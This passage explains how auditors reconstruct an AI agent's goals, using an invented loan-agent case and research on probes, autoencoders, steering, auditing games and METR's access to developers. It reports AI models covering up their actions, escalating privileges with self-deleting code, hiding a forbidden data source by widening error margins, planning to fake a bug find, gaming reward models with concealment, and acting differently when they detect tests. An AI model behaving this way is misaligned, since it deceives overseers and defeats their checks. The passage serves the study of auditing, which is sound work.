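The main objection to these experiments is that a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. In a 2025 study of simulated scenarios, Anthropic found that a model misbehaved less when it said it was in a test and more when it said the situation was real. In Anthropic's 2026 simulations of the security incidents, the opposite seemed to happen, with models taking severely harmful actions only in runs where they had described at least part of the situation as fake. So a loan agent that suspected a test might refer applications more carefully, or it might decline them more freely because no real applicant would suffer.

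Models recognise tests fairly often. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites Anthropic's study of its models' internal representations. The study found signs of test recognition in about 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, in 16% of a test of destructive coding, and in under 1% of real conversations. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), researchers trained simple classifiers on the activations of six models. For every model, the best classifier ranked a test prompt above a deployment prompt more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

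The exact rates are uncertain. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found in *EvalDetectBench* that changing which model wrote the deployment transcripts could change how models ranked. Questions that revealed recognition well in one model could do little better than chance in another.

Recognising a test does not necessarily change a model's behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one study in which models' statements about being tested had little effect on what they did, and another that found a compliance gap of more than one percentage point in only five of 25 models. But a model can recognise a test without saying so. Lynch and colleagues report that suppressing the internal representation of being tested raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of blackmail in one scenario from 0% to about 7%.

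Re-runs from a real record are less prone to this problem than invented scenarios. The loan agent's context came from real applications, and an unchanged re-run gives the model the same text, so it has no new clue that it is being tested until it receives a new tool result. If it already suspected a test on 3 June, that suspicion was part of the original situation and belongs in the baseline. The risk comes mainly from the auditor's edits and any simulated replies.

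Models can sometimes detect edits to their earlier output. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted text that contradicted a model's usual preferences, such as a liking for blockbuster games in a model that normally chose indie ones. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9% to 35% of these insertions, depending on where they were, and never flagged unedited text. With more explicit questioning, it detected up to 95% of insertions in its reasoning. It also often returned to its usual preference without mentioning anything odd. In a separate test, Opus 4.5 cited hidden formatting tags that the researchers' software had left in the transcripts.

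The auditor should therefore edit instructions and tool results where possible, not the agent's own words, and match the original formatting exactly. The deadline is hard to remove this way if the agent wrote about 11:00 earlier in the hour. Deleting only the lender's instruction would leave the context inconsistent, and deleting the agent's remarks as well would alter its own output. The auditor could start the re-run at 10:00, before the agent had written about the deadline, but would then have to simulate many more tool results.

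The auditor can check for remaining problems by counting how often the agent mentions a test in each condition, although finding no mentions proves little. A better check is to use the lender's logs to see how often the agent skipped referral for similar applications late in the hour during real work. If it did so for about 78% of them, the baseline is believable. If it did so for only 30%, the re-runs probably differ from the real situation in some way that matters, and the auditor should find out how before relying on the 54 points.

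## Looking for goals inside the model

The re-runs measured how often the agent declined 4417 under different conditions. An auditor with access to the model's weights can also examine its activations, the numbers it computed while producing the refusal. The lender would almost certainly not have stored these, but the auditor can often recompute them.

### Recomputing the internal state

A language model turns each token of its context into a long list of numbers, and each layer updates that list. The model converts the final version into a score for every possible next token. All these numbers depend only on the weights and the tokens up to that point. Any randomness comes afterwards, when the software picks the next token, and the transcript shows which one it picked. An investigator who has the weights and the exact text can therefore run the text through the model once, without generating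 anything, and recover its internal state at 10:42.

The rounding differences that can derail a replay usually stay small here, because the investigator supplies every token.

Recomputing activations from the text also saves a lot of storage. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, produces 8,192 numbers per token at each of its 80 layers. At two bytes per number, the activations for a 10,000-token context take up about 13 gigabytes, while the text takes up about 40 kilobytes.

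The method fails in these cases:

- **Missing tokens.** If the lender kept only a summary of the agent's reasoning, the investigator lacks text that the model was reading as it decided. Instructions that the provider added out of the lender's sight cause the same problem.
- **Deleted weights.** A later version of the model would compute different activations from the same text.
- **Altered software.** A provider might store the weights with fewer digits to save memory, or adjust the activations while the model runs. The investigator would need to do the same.

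If the agent uses a closed model, only its developer can do this work or give someone else the access to do it.

### What a probe can show

A probe is a simple test for one concept that the researcher chooses in advance. To assess H3, the auditor might want to know whether the agent represented the referral desk as closed:

1. Write several hundred pairs of contexts that are identical except for the desk's status.
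2. Pass them through the model and record the activations from one layer, at the same point in each text.
3. Average the activations for "closed" and for "open", and subtract the second average from the first. The result is called a direction.
4. Multiply each number in the activation from 10:42 by the matching number in the direction, and add up the results to get a score.
5. Check the method on pairs that played no part in step 3.

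Suppose an activation had only three numbers. If the averages were (2, 1, 0) for "closed" and (0, 1, 1) for "open", the direction would be (2, 0, −1). The closed average would score 4 and the open average −1. An activation of (1.5, 3, 0.2) at 10:42 would score 2 × 1.5 − 0.2 = 2.8, which is much closer to the closed average's score.

This is a correlation. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper from Anthropic's interpretability researchers, points out that a probe may recover information that the model encodes but doesn't use. The desk probe might also respond to the word "closed" in an old message even after the agent has read a correction. The auditor should include corrected messages among the test contexts to check for this.

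The desk's status is easy to label. To train a probe that detects "trying to clear the queue", however, the auditor would need examples in which the agent was known to have that goal, and nobody has any. The auditor could create some by telling the agent to rush, but the probe might then detect the instruction rather than the goal.

### Sparse autoencoders and steering

Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder without choosing a concept first. It is a small network that converts each activation into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list. It is trained to do this accurately while using as few non-zero numbers as possible. Each position in the list is a feature, and researchers label it by reading the texts in which it is most active. If those texts are about missed trains and late homework, they might label it "time pressure".

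If that feature was active at 10:42, the auditor has a candidate concept. But the label is someone's interpretation of a sample of texts, and the feature may also respond to something unrelated.

Steering tests whether a concept affects behaviour. The researcher takes a direction, for instance from a probe or an autoencoder feature, and adds a multiple of it to the activations while the model writes, or subtracts one to weaken the concept. Suppose subtracting a "deadline" direction reduces the number of runs that skip referral from 78 in 100 to 40, while subtracting a random direction of the same size reduces it only to 74. This would be good evidence that the agent's representation of the deadline contributed to its skipping referral.

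But the results can be hard to interpret. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's pre-release tests, Anthropic describes a session in which an early version searched a computer's memory for login credentials it hadn't been given. A feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active during the search. Weakening this feature made the model search less, because it tried ordinary methods instead. Moderately strengthening it also reduced searching, because the model more often stopped and refused. Anthropic believes the feature represents both the risky act and a negative attitude towards it. An auditor who had only strengthened the feature might have concluded that it simply prevents such searches.

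### A game with a known answer

Nobody knows the true goal behind the refusal of 4417, so nobody can check the auditor's answer. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a test that avoids this problem by training a goal into a model and asking people who don't know the goal to find it.

Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second AI system that imitates human judgement and scores the chatbot's replies. Anthropic invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. It used AI-written documents to teach Claude 3.5 Haiku that reward models make these errors, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. Haiku would readily admit to seeking a high score, so Anthropic also trained it never to reveal this.

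The model also exploited the other five errors, although it had never practised doing so. The only thing the 52 behaviours have in common is that the model had learned that reward models score them highly. Anthropic therefore concluded that the model's objective was to get a high score. The evidence for this "known" goal came from the model's training and behaviour, not its internals.

Anthropic gave four teams of researchers different levels of access to the model. One team did not get the sample of training data that the others received. After an open investigation, Anthropic showed the teams one of the odd behaviours and asked what caused it and what else the model did for the same reason.

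Three teams found the right answer, and the team without training data failed. One researcher on the best-performing team found the documents about reward models in only 90 minutes. The team gave the model a sentence describing an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the autoencoder features that became active until they found one that responded to those documents.

The teams also tried methods that didn't involve the model's internals. They asked the model to rate its own sycophancy, and it answered 8.5 out of 10. When they began its answer with a fake private note about what not to mention, it sometimes revealed that it was avoiding the subject of reward models.

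The 90-minute result is weaker evidence for reading a model's internals than it looks. Anthropic later found that the winning team could have done without the autoencoder, because searching the training data for text with a similar meaning to the team's sentence turned up the documents equally well.

In another test, the autoencoder helped explain why the model put chocolate in an omelette, which a search of the training data couldn't do. Searching for similar text finds only more recipes. But some of the features active while the model wrote the recipe were about reward-model errors, and Anthropic switched these on and off to show that they caused the model to add the chocolate. This is close to what the auditor of 4417 needs, because it connects a particular choice to a concept and shows that the concept affected the choice.

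Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from one game with four teams. It also notes that a small set of documents is unlikely to explain everything wrong with a real model. Like the team that failed, the auditor of 4417 probably wouldn't have any training data.

### Repeating the experiment on an open model

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (December 2025), Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues trained a similar hidden objective into Llama 3.3 70B and published the model. They used a simpler method, training the model on pairs of better and worse replies.

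Two techniques from the original study worked much less well. One has the model write the user's side of a conversation, and the other has it complete a third-person text about "the assistant". They originally revealed information about reward-model errors in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples, respectively. In the replication, the rates fell to almost zero after the researchers trained the model to hide its objective.

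The researchers then looked inside the model with an autoencoder that another company, Goodfire, had trained on the ordinary Llama model. One feature was active when the model quoted a country's population for no reason, added unnecessary decimal places, recommended films or urged people to vote. These habits all exploit reward-model errors. The feature was also active on the documents describing those errors, so the model had apparently connected the habits internally.

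In the original Llama, however, the same feature responds mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry. An auditor might have labelled it "chemistry terms" and investigated no further. Sheshadri and colleagues already knew what they were looking for and did not run a new auditing game, so they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team find the objective.

### Success rates by tool

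In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared auditing tools on a larger scale. They built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as arguing against AI regulation or giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each version 16 times with each tool. The agent could always chat with the model, and it ended each attempt with ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. An attempt succeeded if any guess was right.

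| Tool added to ordinary chat | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a second AI model writing many varied openings | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side, with the same kind of help | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of a reply, with the same kind of help | 51.6% |
| The same techniques without help | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of test conversations from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
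| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Every tool that did clearly better overall than ordinary chat worked without looking inside the model. Autoencoders gave little benefit with any type of model. Steering models towards honesty hurt the investigation because they often confessed to misconduct they had never been trained to commit, and the investigator followed these false leads.

Internal tools helped with some models. On the group that was easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. For one model that argued against AI regulation, the investigator succeeded in one of 16 attempts with chat alone, eight with the autoencoder, and 14 with a tool that describes activations in words. Two of the outside methods succeeded 15 times on the same model. On models with the more effective concealment training, the internal tools were on average 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points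 worse than chat alone.

Part of the problem was that the investigator misused good evidence. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing code that only worked for the expected tests. The autoencoder returned features about the input and output formats of programming contests, which are closely related to this cheating. But the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. An expert might have done better with the same output.

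These percentages don't measure how often an auditor could explain a decision like 4417. Finding an unknown behaviour is harder than choosing between H1, H2 and H3, but a regulator would have little use for a report with ten guesses. The benchmark also tests for trained dispositions, not the operative goal at one moment.

Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge this, citing evidence that narrow training changes a small and fairly interpretable part of a model. A tendency that developed gradually throughout training might be more spread out. The team recommends testing tools on models trained in many different ways, and used two methods to plant behaviours and two to train concealment. Comparing the resulting models showed that tools that work on one type can fail on another. But all 56 models have planted behaviours, so the benchmark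 can't measure how much harder natural ones are to find.

### Turning activations into words

An autoencoder can leave the auditor with a long list of features to interpret, but some newer tools produce text instead. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes language models trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. An auditor could submit the activations from 10:42 and ask whether the referral desk was open.

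An oracle is a language model, so its answers can also be made up. Anthropic uses a related tool called an activation verbalizer, which writes a short description of the activation at a single token. Anthropic warns that these descriptions may contain made-up details, but it treats consistent mentions of the same concept, especially across several tokens, as solid evidence that the concept is present in the activations.

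*Verbalizable Representations*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, introduces a method that leaves less room for invention, the Jacobian lens or J-lens. It works as follows:

1. For an activation in a middle layer, calculate how a small change in each of its numbers would change the model's final layer, at that token and at later ones.
2. Average the results over 1,000 varied prompts. This gives a table of numbers, *J*, for each layer.
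3. Multiply the activation you want to read by *J*, then convert the result into a score for every token, in the same way that the model converts its final layer.

If *h* is the activation and *W* is the model's own table for converting its final layer into token scores, the result is:

lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* · norm(*J h*))

Here "norm" rescales the numbers and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. The top-ranked words are those the activation tends to make the model output, now or later, though the model may never output them in this conversation.

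In one experiment, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport. Just before the model answered, "Soccer" was prominent in the lens's output. When the researchers replaced the "Soccer" direction with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". The lens had therefore detected something that the model used, at least when reporting what it was thinking of.

They also tried the lens on the model from the auditing game. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 words at the start of the model's replies, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word ever appeared in a version without the hidden objective. Here too the researchers knew the hidden objective in advance. An auditor who didn't know it would have had to notice the two words in a list that also contained "ai", "chat" and "assistant".

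One example from Anthropic's pre-release checks of Claude Opus 4.6 involves a goal that nobody had planted. The model failed to find a bug in an operating system's kernel, so it planned to insert one and present it as a discovery. At the comma where the plan changed, the lens showed "panic". On the word "add", the lens showed "fake", before the model had written anything that suggested deception.

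The J-lens can identify only concepts that a single token can express, and it doesn't show how those concepts relate to each other. If it returned "referral", "closed" and "eleven" for application 4417, that could mean the agent believed that the desk was already closed, or that it would close at eleven.

### Two recorded cover-ups

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses whether AI agents inside four companies had the means, motive and opportunity to operate without permission. Its evidence includes system cards. In the one for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic uses internal evidence to interpret two coding sessions in which early versions of the model covered up their actions. Anthropic has not seen this behaviour in the final version.

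In one session, the model needed to edit files it had no permission to change. It found a way to run code with higher privileges by adding it to a configuration file, and described the approach as "sneaky". It also designed the code to delete itself afterwards. According to a comment in the code, this was to keep later comparisons between files clean, which is plausible. As with the deleted log entries under SB 53, the deletion alone doesn't show whether the model was tidying up or hiding what it did.

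As the model ran the cleanup commands, features labelled as strategic manipulation became active, and the verbalizer produced the description "cleanup to avoid detection". This is evidence that the model was hiding its actions. But both tools read activations from the same model, so their results are not independent, and they may partly reflect its earlier use of "sneaky". Anthropic does not report steering the model in this session to check whether the wish to avoid detection affected what it did.

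In the other session, the model had instructions not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. Its search was too broad and returned the answer. The model submitted that number without saying where it came from, and widened the margin of error so that the answer would look "tight but not implausibly tight".

That phrase is from the model's own reasoning, so a reader of the transcript could have detected the concealment without any internal evidence. The activations did add evidence about the search itself. No concerning features were active when the model wrote the search, but features related to cheating became active once the answer had appeared. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the search was an accident. This inference is weaker than the one about concealment because it relies on the absence of active features.

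### From an active concept to a goal

Suppose the auditor finds that a "time pressure" feature was strongly active just before the agent declined 4417. This would fit H2, but the feature could have been active for other reasons.

The agent might only have been reading about the deadline. When Anthropic monitored Mythos Preview during training, it flagged transcripts in which a feature of interest reached the top 1% of its usual range. It then had to discard groups of transcripts in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction that mentioned it. Features can also exceed a threshold by chance, so an auditor who checked 500 features against a 1% threshold would expect about five to exceed it in an ordinary transcript.

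Telling a model to ignore a concept can also activate it. In the J-lens experiments, the researchers asked models to copy a sentence while ignoring a concept. The concept appeared in the lens less often than when they told the models to think about it, but more often than when they didn't mention it. If the lender had told its agent not to let the deadline affect its decisions, "deadline" might well appear in the agent's activations even if the agent was following the instruction.

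An active feature for wrongdoing doesn't prove that the model thought it was doing wrong. In another session from the Mythos Preview card, safety software blocked the model from putting a dangerous setting into a script, so the model planned to leave a place where the user could add it later. Features for secrecy and policy violations became active, but the verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model considered the workaround legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked the act of getting around a check, not a belief that this was wrong.

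Researchers can answer some of these objections by changing the concept inside the model and observing how its behaviour changes, as Anthropic did with the chocolate. The J-lens researchers did this with Sonnet 4.5's recognition that it was being tested for blackmail. When they removed directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional" from its activations, the share of runs in which it described the scenario as a test fell from 71% to 3%, and its rate of blackmail rose. It still usually refused on ethical grounds, so recognising the test was one reason for its good behaviour, but not the main one.

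But a direction can affect what a model does without representing its goal. Anthropic found that steering an early version of Mythos Preview towards "peaceful" and "relaxed" made it more likely to take destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission, apparently because it paused to think less often. Similarly, if subtracting the "deadline" direction reduces the refusals, the agent may have wanted to clear the queue, or believed that a referral after 11:00 would be useless to the applicant. To distinguish these explanations, the auditor still needs the re-run in which another team will finish the queue whatever the agent does.

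The unchanged re-runs all started from the same context, and so from practically the same activations, yet the agent declined 4417 without referral in 78 of them and referred it in 22. The internal state at the start therefore can't fully explain the choice. The auditor should compare the activations a little later, as the agent writes about the application. If "time pressure" is just as strong in the runs that end in referral, it does little to explain the refusals. If it is much stronger in the refusals, the auditor has a reason to steer it and see whether the number of refusals changes.

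### When the tools find nothing

The lender's agent may have been rushing even if no tool detected any sign of it, though the lender might argue otherwise. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) investigates oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. It distinguishes information present in the activations from information the oracle can put into words, so an oracle's failure to mention the deadline might only reflect a fault in the oracle.

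The J-lens also describes only part of what happens inside a model, accounting for at most 10% of the variation in activations. In one test, a model had to continue a story set in the past. It used the past tense, but "past" didn't appear in the lens until the researchers asked when the events took place. The model had used the information in a form that the lens could not detect.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* warns that the lens could miss misconduct in the same way if training had made the misconduct automatic. For example, if a loan agent had learned to hurry out of habit, the lens might show no trace of "deadline". The paper recommends using the lens alongside other methods and does not claim that it is enough by itself.

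The auditor can measure how much a negative result should count by telling copies of the agent to put speed first and checking how often the tool detects this priority. Suppose the tool finds a signal in 60 of 100 such runs, and in five of 100 runs where the agent has no reason to hurry. If H2 and H3 each start at a probability of 0.5, a negative result lowers H2 only to 0.30. If the tool detected 95 of the 100 hurried runs instead of 60, a negative result would lower H2 to 0.05. However, an explicit order to hurry probably leaves a clearer trace than unprompted haste, so the tool may miss more real cases than this check suggests.

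## Deciding what an audit finding may claim

The records and re-runs for application 4417 support some statements about the agent much better than others. An auditor needs a reliable log to say "the agent declined the application without a referral", and needs experiments as well to say "the agent was rushing". The auditor has to decide how much the finding should claim.

### Six claims and the evidence they need

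The table starts with the claim that needs the least evidence. The ordering is a proposal and doesn't come from any law or standard.

| Claim | Least evidence that supports it | For application 4417 |
|---|---|---|
| What the lender told the agent to do | The instructions, permissions and limits in force at the time | Refer doubtful applications, and meet the hourly deadline |
| What the agent did | An action log that matches another system's records | It declined 4417 at 10:42 and sent no referral |
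| The agent departed from an instruction | Both of the above, plus any fact the instruction depends on | It had rated 4417 borderline, so the instruction to refer applied |
| The agent wrote that it had a certain aim | The raw reasoning text from the run, with its time | It wrote that a referral wouldn't come back before 11:00 |
| One explanation survived experiments that could have refuted it | Many re-runs of the same model from the recorded context, with a change that tests each rival explanation | Removing the deadline cut skipped referrals from 78 to 24 in 100 |
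| The aim reflects a trained disposition | The same tendency in many different situations, plus training records or earlier versions of the model | None |

Each claim needs its own evidence. A provider could have excellent evidence that its model tends to rush and still not know whether the agent rushed on 4417.

Proving that the agent wrote something is about as easy as proving that it did something. The claim about its writing comes later in the table because readers tend to treat a written aim as the real one. Anthropic made a similar mistake when it largely accepted Mythos 5's statements that it was in a simulation.

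Instructions can also conflict. If the agent could not both refer 4417 and meet the deadline, the auditor can report which instruction it followed but should not call the refusal disobedience.

A claim about a trained disposition covers situations that nobody has tested. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that the company can't put a model in every possible environment, so it combines fixed tests, observation of real use, and AI agents that search for bad behaviour. Test results don't always carry over to real use. OpenAI found that models that often reasoned about the evaluation respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests. Still, models with better test scores tended to behave better in real use. The auditor of 4417 has re-run the agent from only one context, which is far too little to conclude that the model tends to rush.

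### Questions that don't depend on the goal

Many compliance questions are about records, instructions and actions, and the auditor can answer them without knowing what the agent was pursuing:

- **Did the lender keep the required logs?** The auditor can inspect the archive.
- **Did the agent stay within its permissions?** The auditor can compare them with its tool calls.
- **Did it refer every application it rated doubtful?** The auditor can compare the ratings with the referrals.
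- **Did it refuse applicants from one ethnic group more often?** The auditor can count the decisions, if the lender has data on ethnicity.

OpenAI's fixed tests for misaligned behaviour often check, for example, whether agents bypass an explicit denial, exceed their permissions or carry out unauthorised requests from other agents. An evaluator can judge each of these by comparing what the agent had permission to do with what it did. Similarly, the Illinois audits mainly concern whether a developer followed its own safety framework.

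An auditor who can settle the question with one of the simpler claims should stop there. If the lender promised applicants that a person would review every doubtful case, it broke that promise whether its agent was rushing or misinformed. A claim about motive would add nothing to that finding and would be easier for the lender's lawyer to dispute.

The auditor does need a claim about the operative goal when a rule or a defence depends on purpose, as California's deception clause does, or when the lender has to decide what to fix.

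### Two findings on application 4417

Suppose the auditor has the records and re-run results from the earlier sections. A finding that overclaims might read:

> The agent declined application 4417 because it wanted to clear its queue. It knew it should refer the application and chose to break the rules, as its own reasoning admits. The lender's AI puts speed before its customers.

The re-runs showed that the deadline mattered, but not that the agent wanted an empty queue. The word "admits" implies that the reasoning text is a confession. The last sentence describes a general tendency, but the evidence comes from one context. The finding also leaves out the fact that the lender set the deadline and the possibility that the agent thought the referral desk was closed.

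A better finding would be:

> At 10:42 on 3 June, the agent declined application 4417 without a referral, although its instructions were to refer doubtful applications. The hourly deadline, also set by the lender, probably made the difference. The agent's log matches the lender's loan system, and in its reasoning the agent called 4417 borderline and cited the deadline. In re-runs from the recorded context, it skipped referral 78 times in 100 with the deadline and 24 times in 100 without it. We reject the explanation that the agent judged 4417 a clear bad risk, because it wrote that the case was borderline and the deadline changed its behaviour. A false belief that the referral desk was closed is unlikely to be the main cause, because correcting the desk's status reduced skipped referrals only from 78 to 75, although the results are compatible with a drop of up to 15 points. We have high confidence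 that the agent did not refer an application it considered doubtful, and moderate confidence that the deadline made the difference. If the original run was typical, the probability that it did is between 69% and 97%, before sampling error. The model's provider supplied no training records and did not tell us whether it had trained the model on the content of its reasoning. We also did not test whether the agent would have referred 4417 if another team had been certain to finish the queue. We therefore make no finding on whether clearing the queue was the agent's aim, or on whether the model tends to rush elsewhere.

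This stops slightly short of H2, which would need the missing test.

### How much access auditors have had

The auditor of 4417 depends on whatever the lender and its provider hand over. Outside assessors of AI developers have often had more access, but under different terms. METR, for example, did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under nondisclosure agreements, with no right to tell outsiders what it found. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* states that METR should not be considered to have audited either model.

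The table compares four later engagements. The terms come from METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the summary of METR's Frontier Risk Report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

| Engagement | What METR could see | Who controlled publication |
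|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's pilot risk report, 2025 | The unredacted report, an internal review of it, sample test data, written and spoken answers, and an interview with one employee | Anthropic checked the text before publication and changed nothing |
| Frontier Risk Report, February to March 2026 | The most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, their raw reasoning, and non-public information about their use and monitoring | Each company approved the release of its non-public information but had no right to approve the report |
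| Review of part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report | Only Anthropic's internal report | Anthropic could redact or veto the review and did neither |
| Team inside Anthropic, announced October 2026 | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors can see | Anthropic can't block publication but can request removals in defined categories |

More access allowed METR to make firmer claims. In the Frontier Risk Report, it concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started small unauthorised operations, but not ones that would be very hard to shut down. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), the breadth of its analysis and the depth of its access let it state this without the caveats of earlier projects. That is METR's assessment of its own work, written for its supporters.

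Claims about dispositions remained hard to support even with non-public evidence. In its pilot report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 was unlikely to have dangerous goals that were stable across interactions. METR mostly agreed, but thought the model might recognise tests without writing about it, or might have learned in training to keep such goals out of its reasoning. METR still accepted that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low, partly because the model's abilities were limited.

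METR had also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that nobody had directly trained the model to produce reasoning that people would approve of. Anthropic first answered that training pressure on the reasoning was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The auditor of 4417 should likewise ask the provider for the records behind such an answer.

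In October 2026, METR proposed a broader kind of alignment assessment. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes METR's request for code and infrastructure access comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. This would include training code and the company's simulation tools. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants incident investigators to be able to run all the models involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff. One aim is to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs. A full investigation could take months.

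In November, OpenAI agreed to a narrower review, in which METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. METR will use samples of the run's transcripts, monitoring records and checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved during training. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledges that this is "less expansive" than METR's proposal. The checkpoints could show whether a tendency grew during that run, but not which earlier training produced it.

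### How much rests on the company's word

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI developers:

- **Limited:** over a few weeks or months, the auditor tests several versions of a model and can read its reasoning, but relies heavily on what the company says.
- **Moderate:** over at least several months, the auditor also gets partial access to the model's internals, samples of training logs and data, and interviews with staff in different roles. The auditor checks that the tested model is the one in use.
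- **High:** over several years, the auditor has full access to all models and can examine any decision. Only very sophisticated deception should escape notice.
- **Very high:** several independent teams monitor the company continuously, inspect its hardware and make unannounced visits, in order to catch deliberate deception.

They recommend limited assurance as a minimum for frontier AI and moderate assurance as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they considered high assurance very difficult at best and very high assurance infeasible. They loosely estimate that a limited-assurance audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and a moderate-assurance audit $1 million or more. The higher levels could cost several million dollars a year.

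These levels describe how far readers can trust an audit, not how much the auditor claims about a goal. At the limited level, an auditor could re-run the loan agent hundreds of times but would have to trust the provider's assurance that the model hadn't changed since June. If the provider had updated it without telling the auditor, the 54-point drop would describe a different model. At the moderate level, the auditor could compare statistical signatures of the two versions, as long as the provider still had the June version or its signature.

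### The dispute over independence

Developers argue that they can't make all the evidence public. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as information about training, is commercially sensitive. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, applies this argument to claims about a model's goals. A developer may claim that no version of its model exploited training in pursuit of a hidden goal, but have evidence too sensitive to publish. An outsider could review that evidence and report only the conclusion.

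Critics object mainly to how much control OpenAI keeps. In September 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four organisations OpenAI chose can read its internal Slack messages. Apollo Research must also involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who isn't on an approved list. Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI, argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over so much. OpenAI responded that no standards for such assessments exist yet, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

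Restrictions on interviews matter more for finding out how training produced a behaviour than for finding out what the model did. Logs can show what the model did, but an engineer may know something about the training that nobody wrote down. A narrow scope can also mislead readers, even when every sentence in the report is true. An assessor who examines one training run can honestly report no sign of a hidden goal in that run, but readers may take this as a claim about the model as a whole.

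Redaction statements partly address the problem by telling readers whether the company removed anything that affects the conclusions. For the 2025 review, METR compared the redacted and unredacted versions of Anthropic's report. METR considered how much was redacted, why, how those reasons weighed against the public interest, and whether the redactions affected its disagreements with the report. It found the redactions justified. However, some of the redacted details, which concerned differences between models, were material to METR's own assessment, so readers had to trust METR on those.

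The redaction statement in the Frontier Risk Report is less reassuring. METR noted redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, and companies removed some supporting details without any note. Any company could also have left the project silently before approving the release of its information. If the companies with the worst results leave, readers won't learn of it from a redaction statement.

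Some newer agreements make refusals more visible. METR can now publicly explain what kinds of information Anthropic asked it to remove and whether it agrees with those requests. Under the terms thezvi quotes, Apollo Research can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But if OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report that and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI also can't demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

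METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies give it access to their models and free usage, according to METR's *Featured Research*. Refusing payment removes the incentive to please a paying client, but METR still needs developers to grant it access. It acknowledges that its need for good working relationships influenced the silent exit option and its reluctance to challenge redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

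Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because Anthropic can revoke METR's authority and METR's staff are too close to people at AI companies to meet the standards for accountants. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to such people. A month after Gyges wrote, Anthropic gave up its power to block METR's reports. This answers part of the criticism, but METR still works at Anthropic by the company's invitation.

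Brundage and colleagues also warn that auditors may fear losing future work or access even if their pay doesn't depend on the result. They want auditors to disclose financial ties and observe waiting periods when moving to or from an audited company. At the high assurance level, they want someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit. Some coauthors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, another of OpenAI's assessors, so their employers could benefit from more demand for audits.

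The lender probably pays the auditor of 4417, so the finding should state who paid, who read the draft, what changes they requested, and which records the lender or the provider refused to release. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an adverse inference, as accounting standards allow, when a company refuses access without adequate justification. If the provider withheld the agent's reasoning, the auditor could report that the provider had failed to support its claims about the agent. But the refusal would not favour H2 over H3, because a provider worried about trade secrets would withhold the reasoning in either case.

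## The Hugging Face incident as a test of reconstruction

The loan case is invented, so its records contain everything the example needs. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was real and left incomplete records, which three parties have used to work out what happened. Hugging Face worked mainly from the attackers' actions, and OpenAI from its own systems. A team from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, read the agents' written reasoning.

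### The attack

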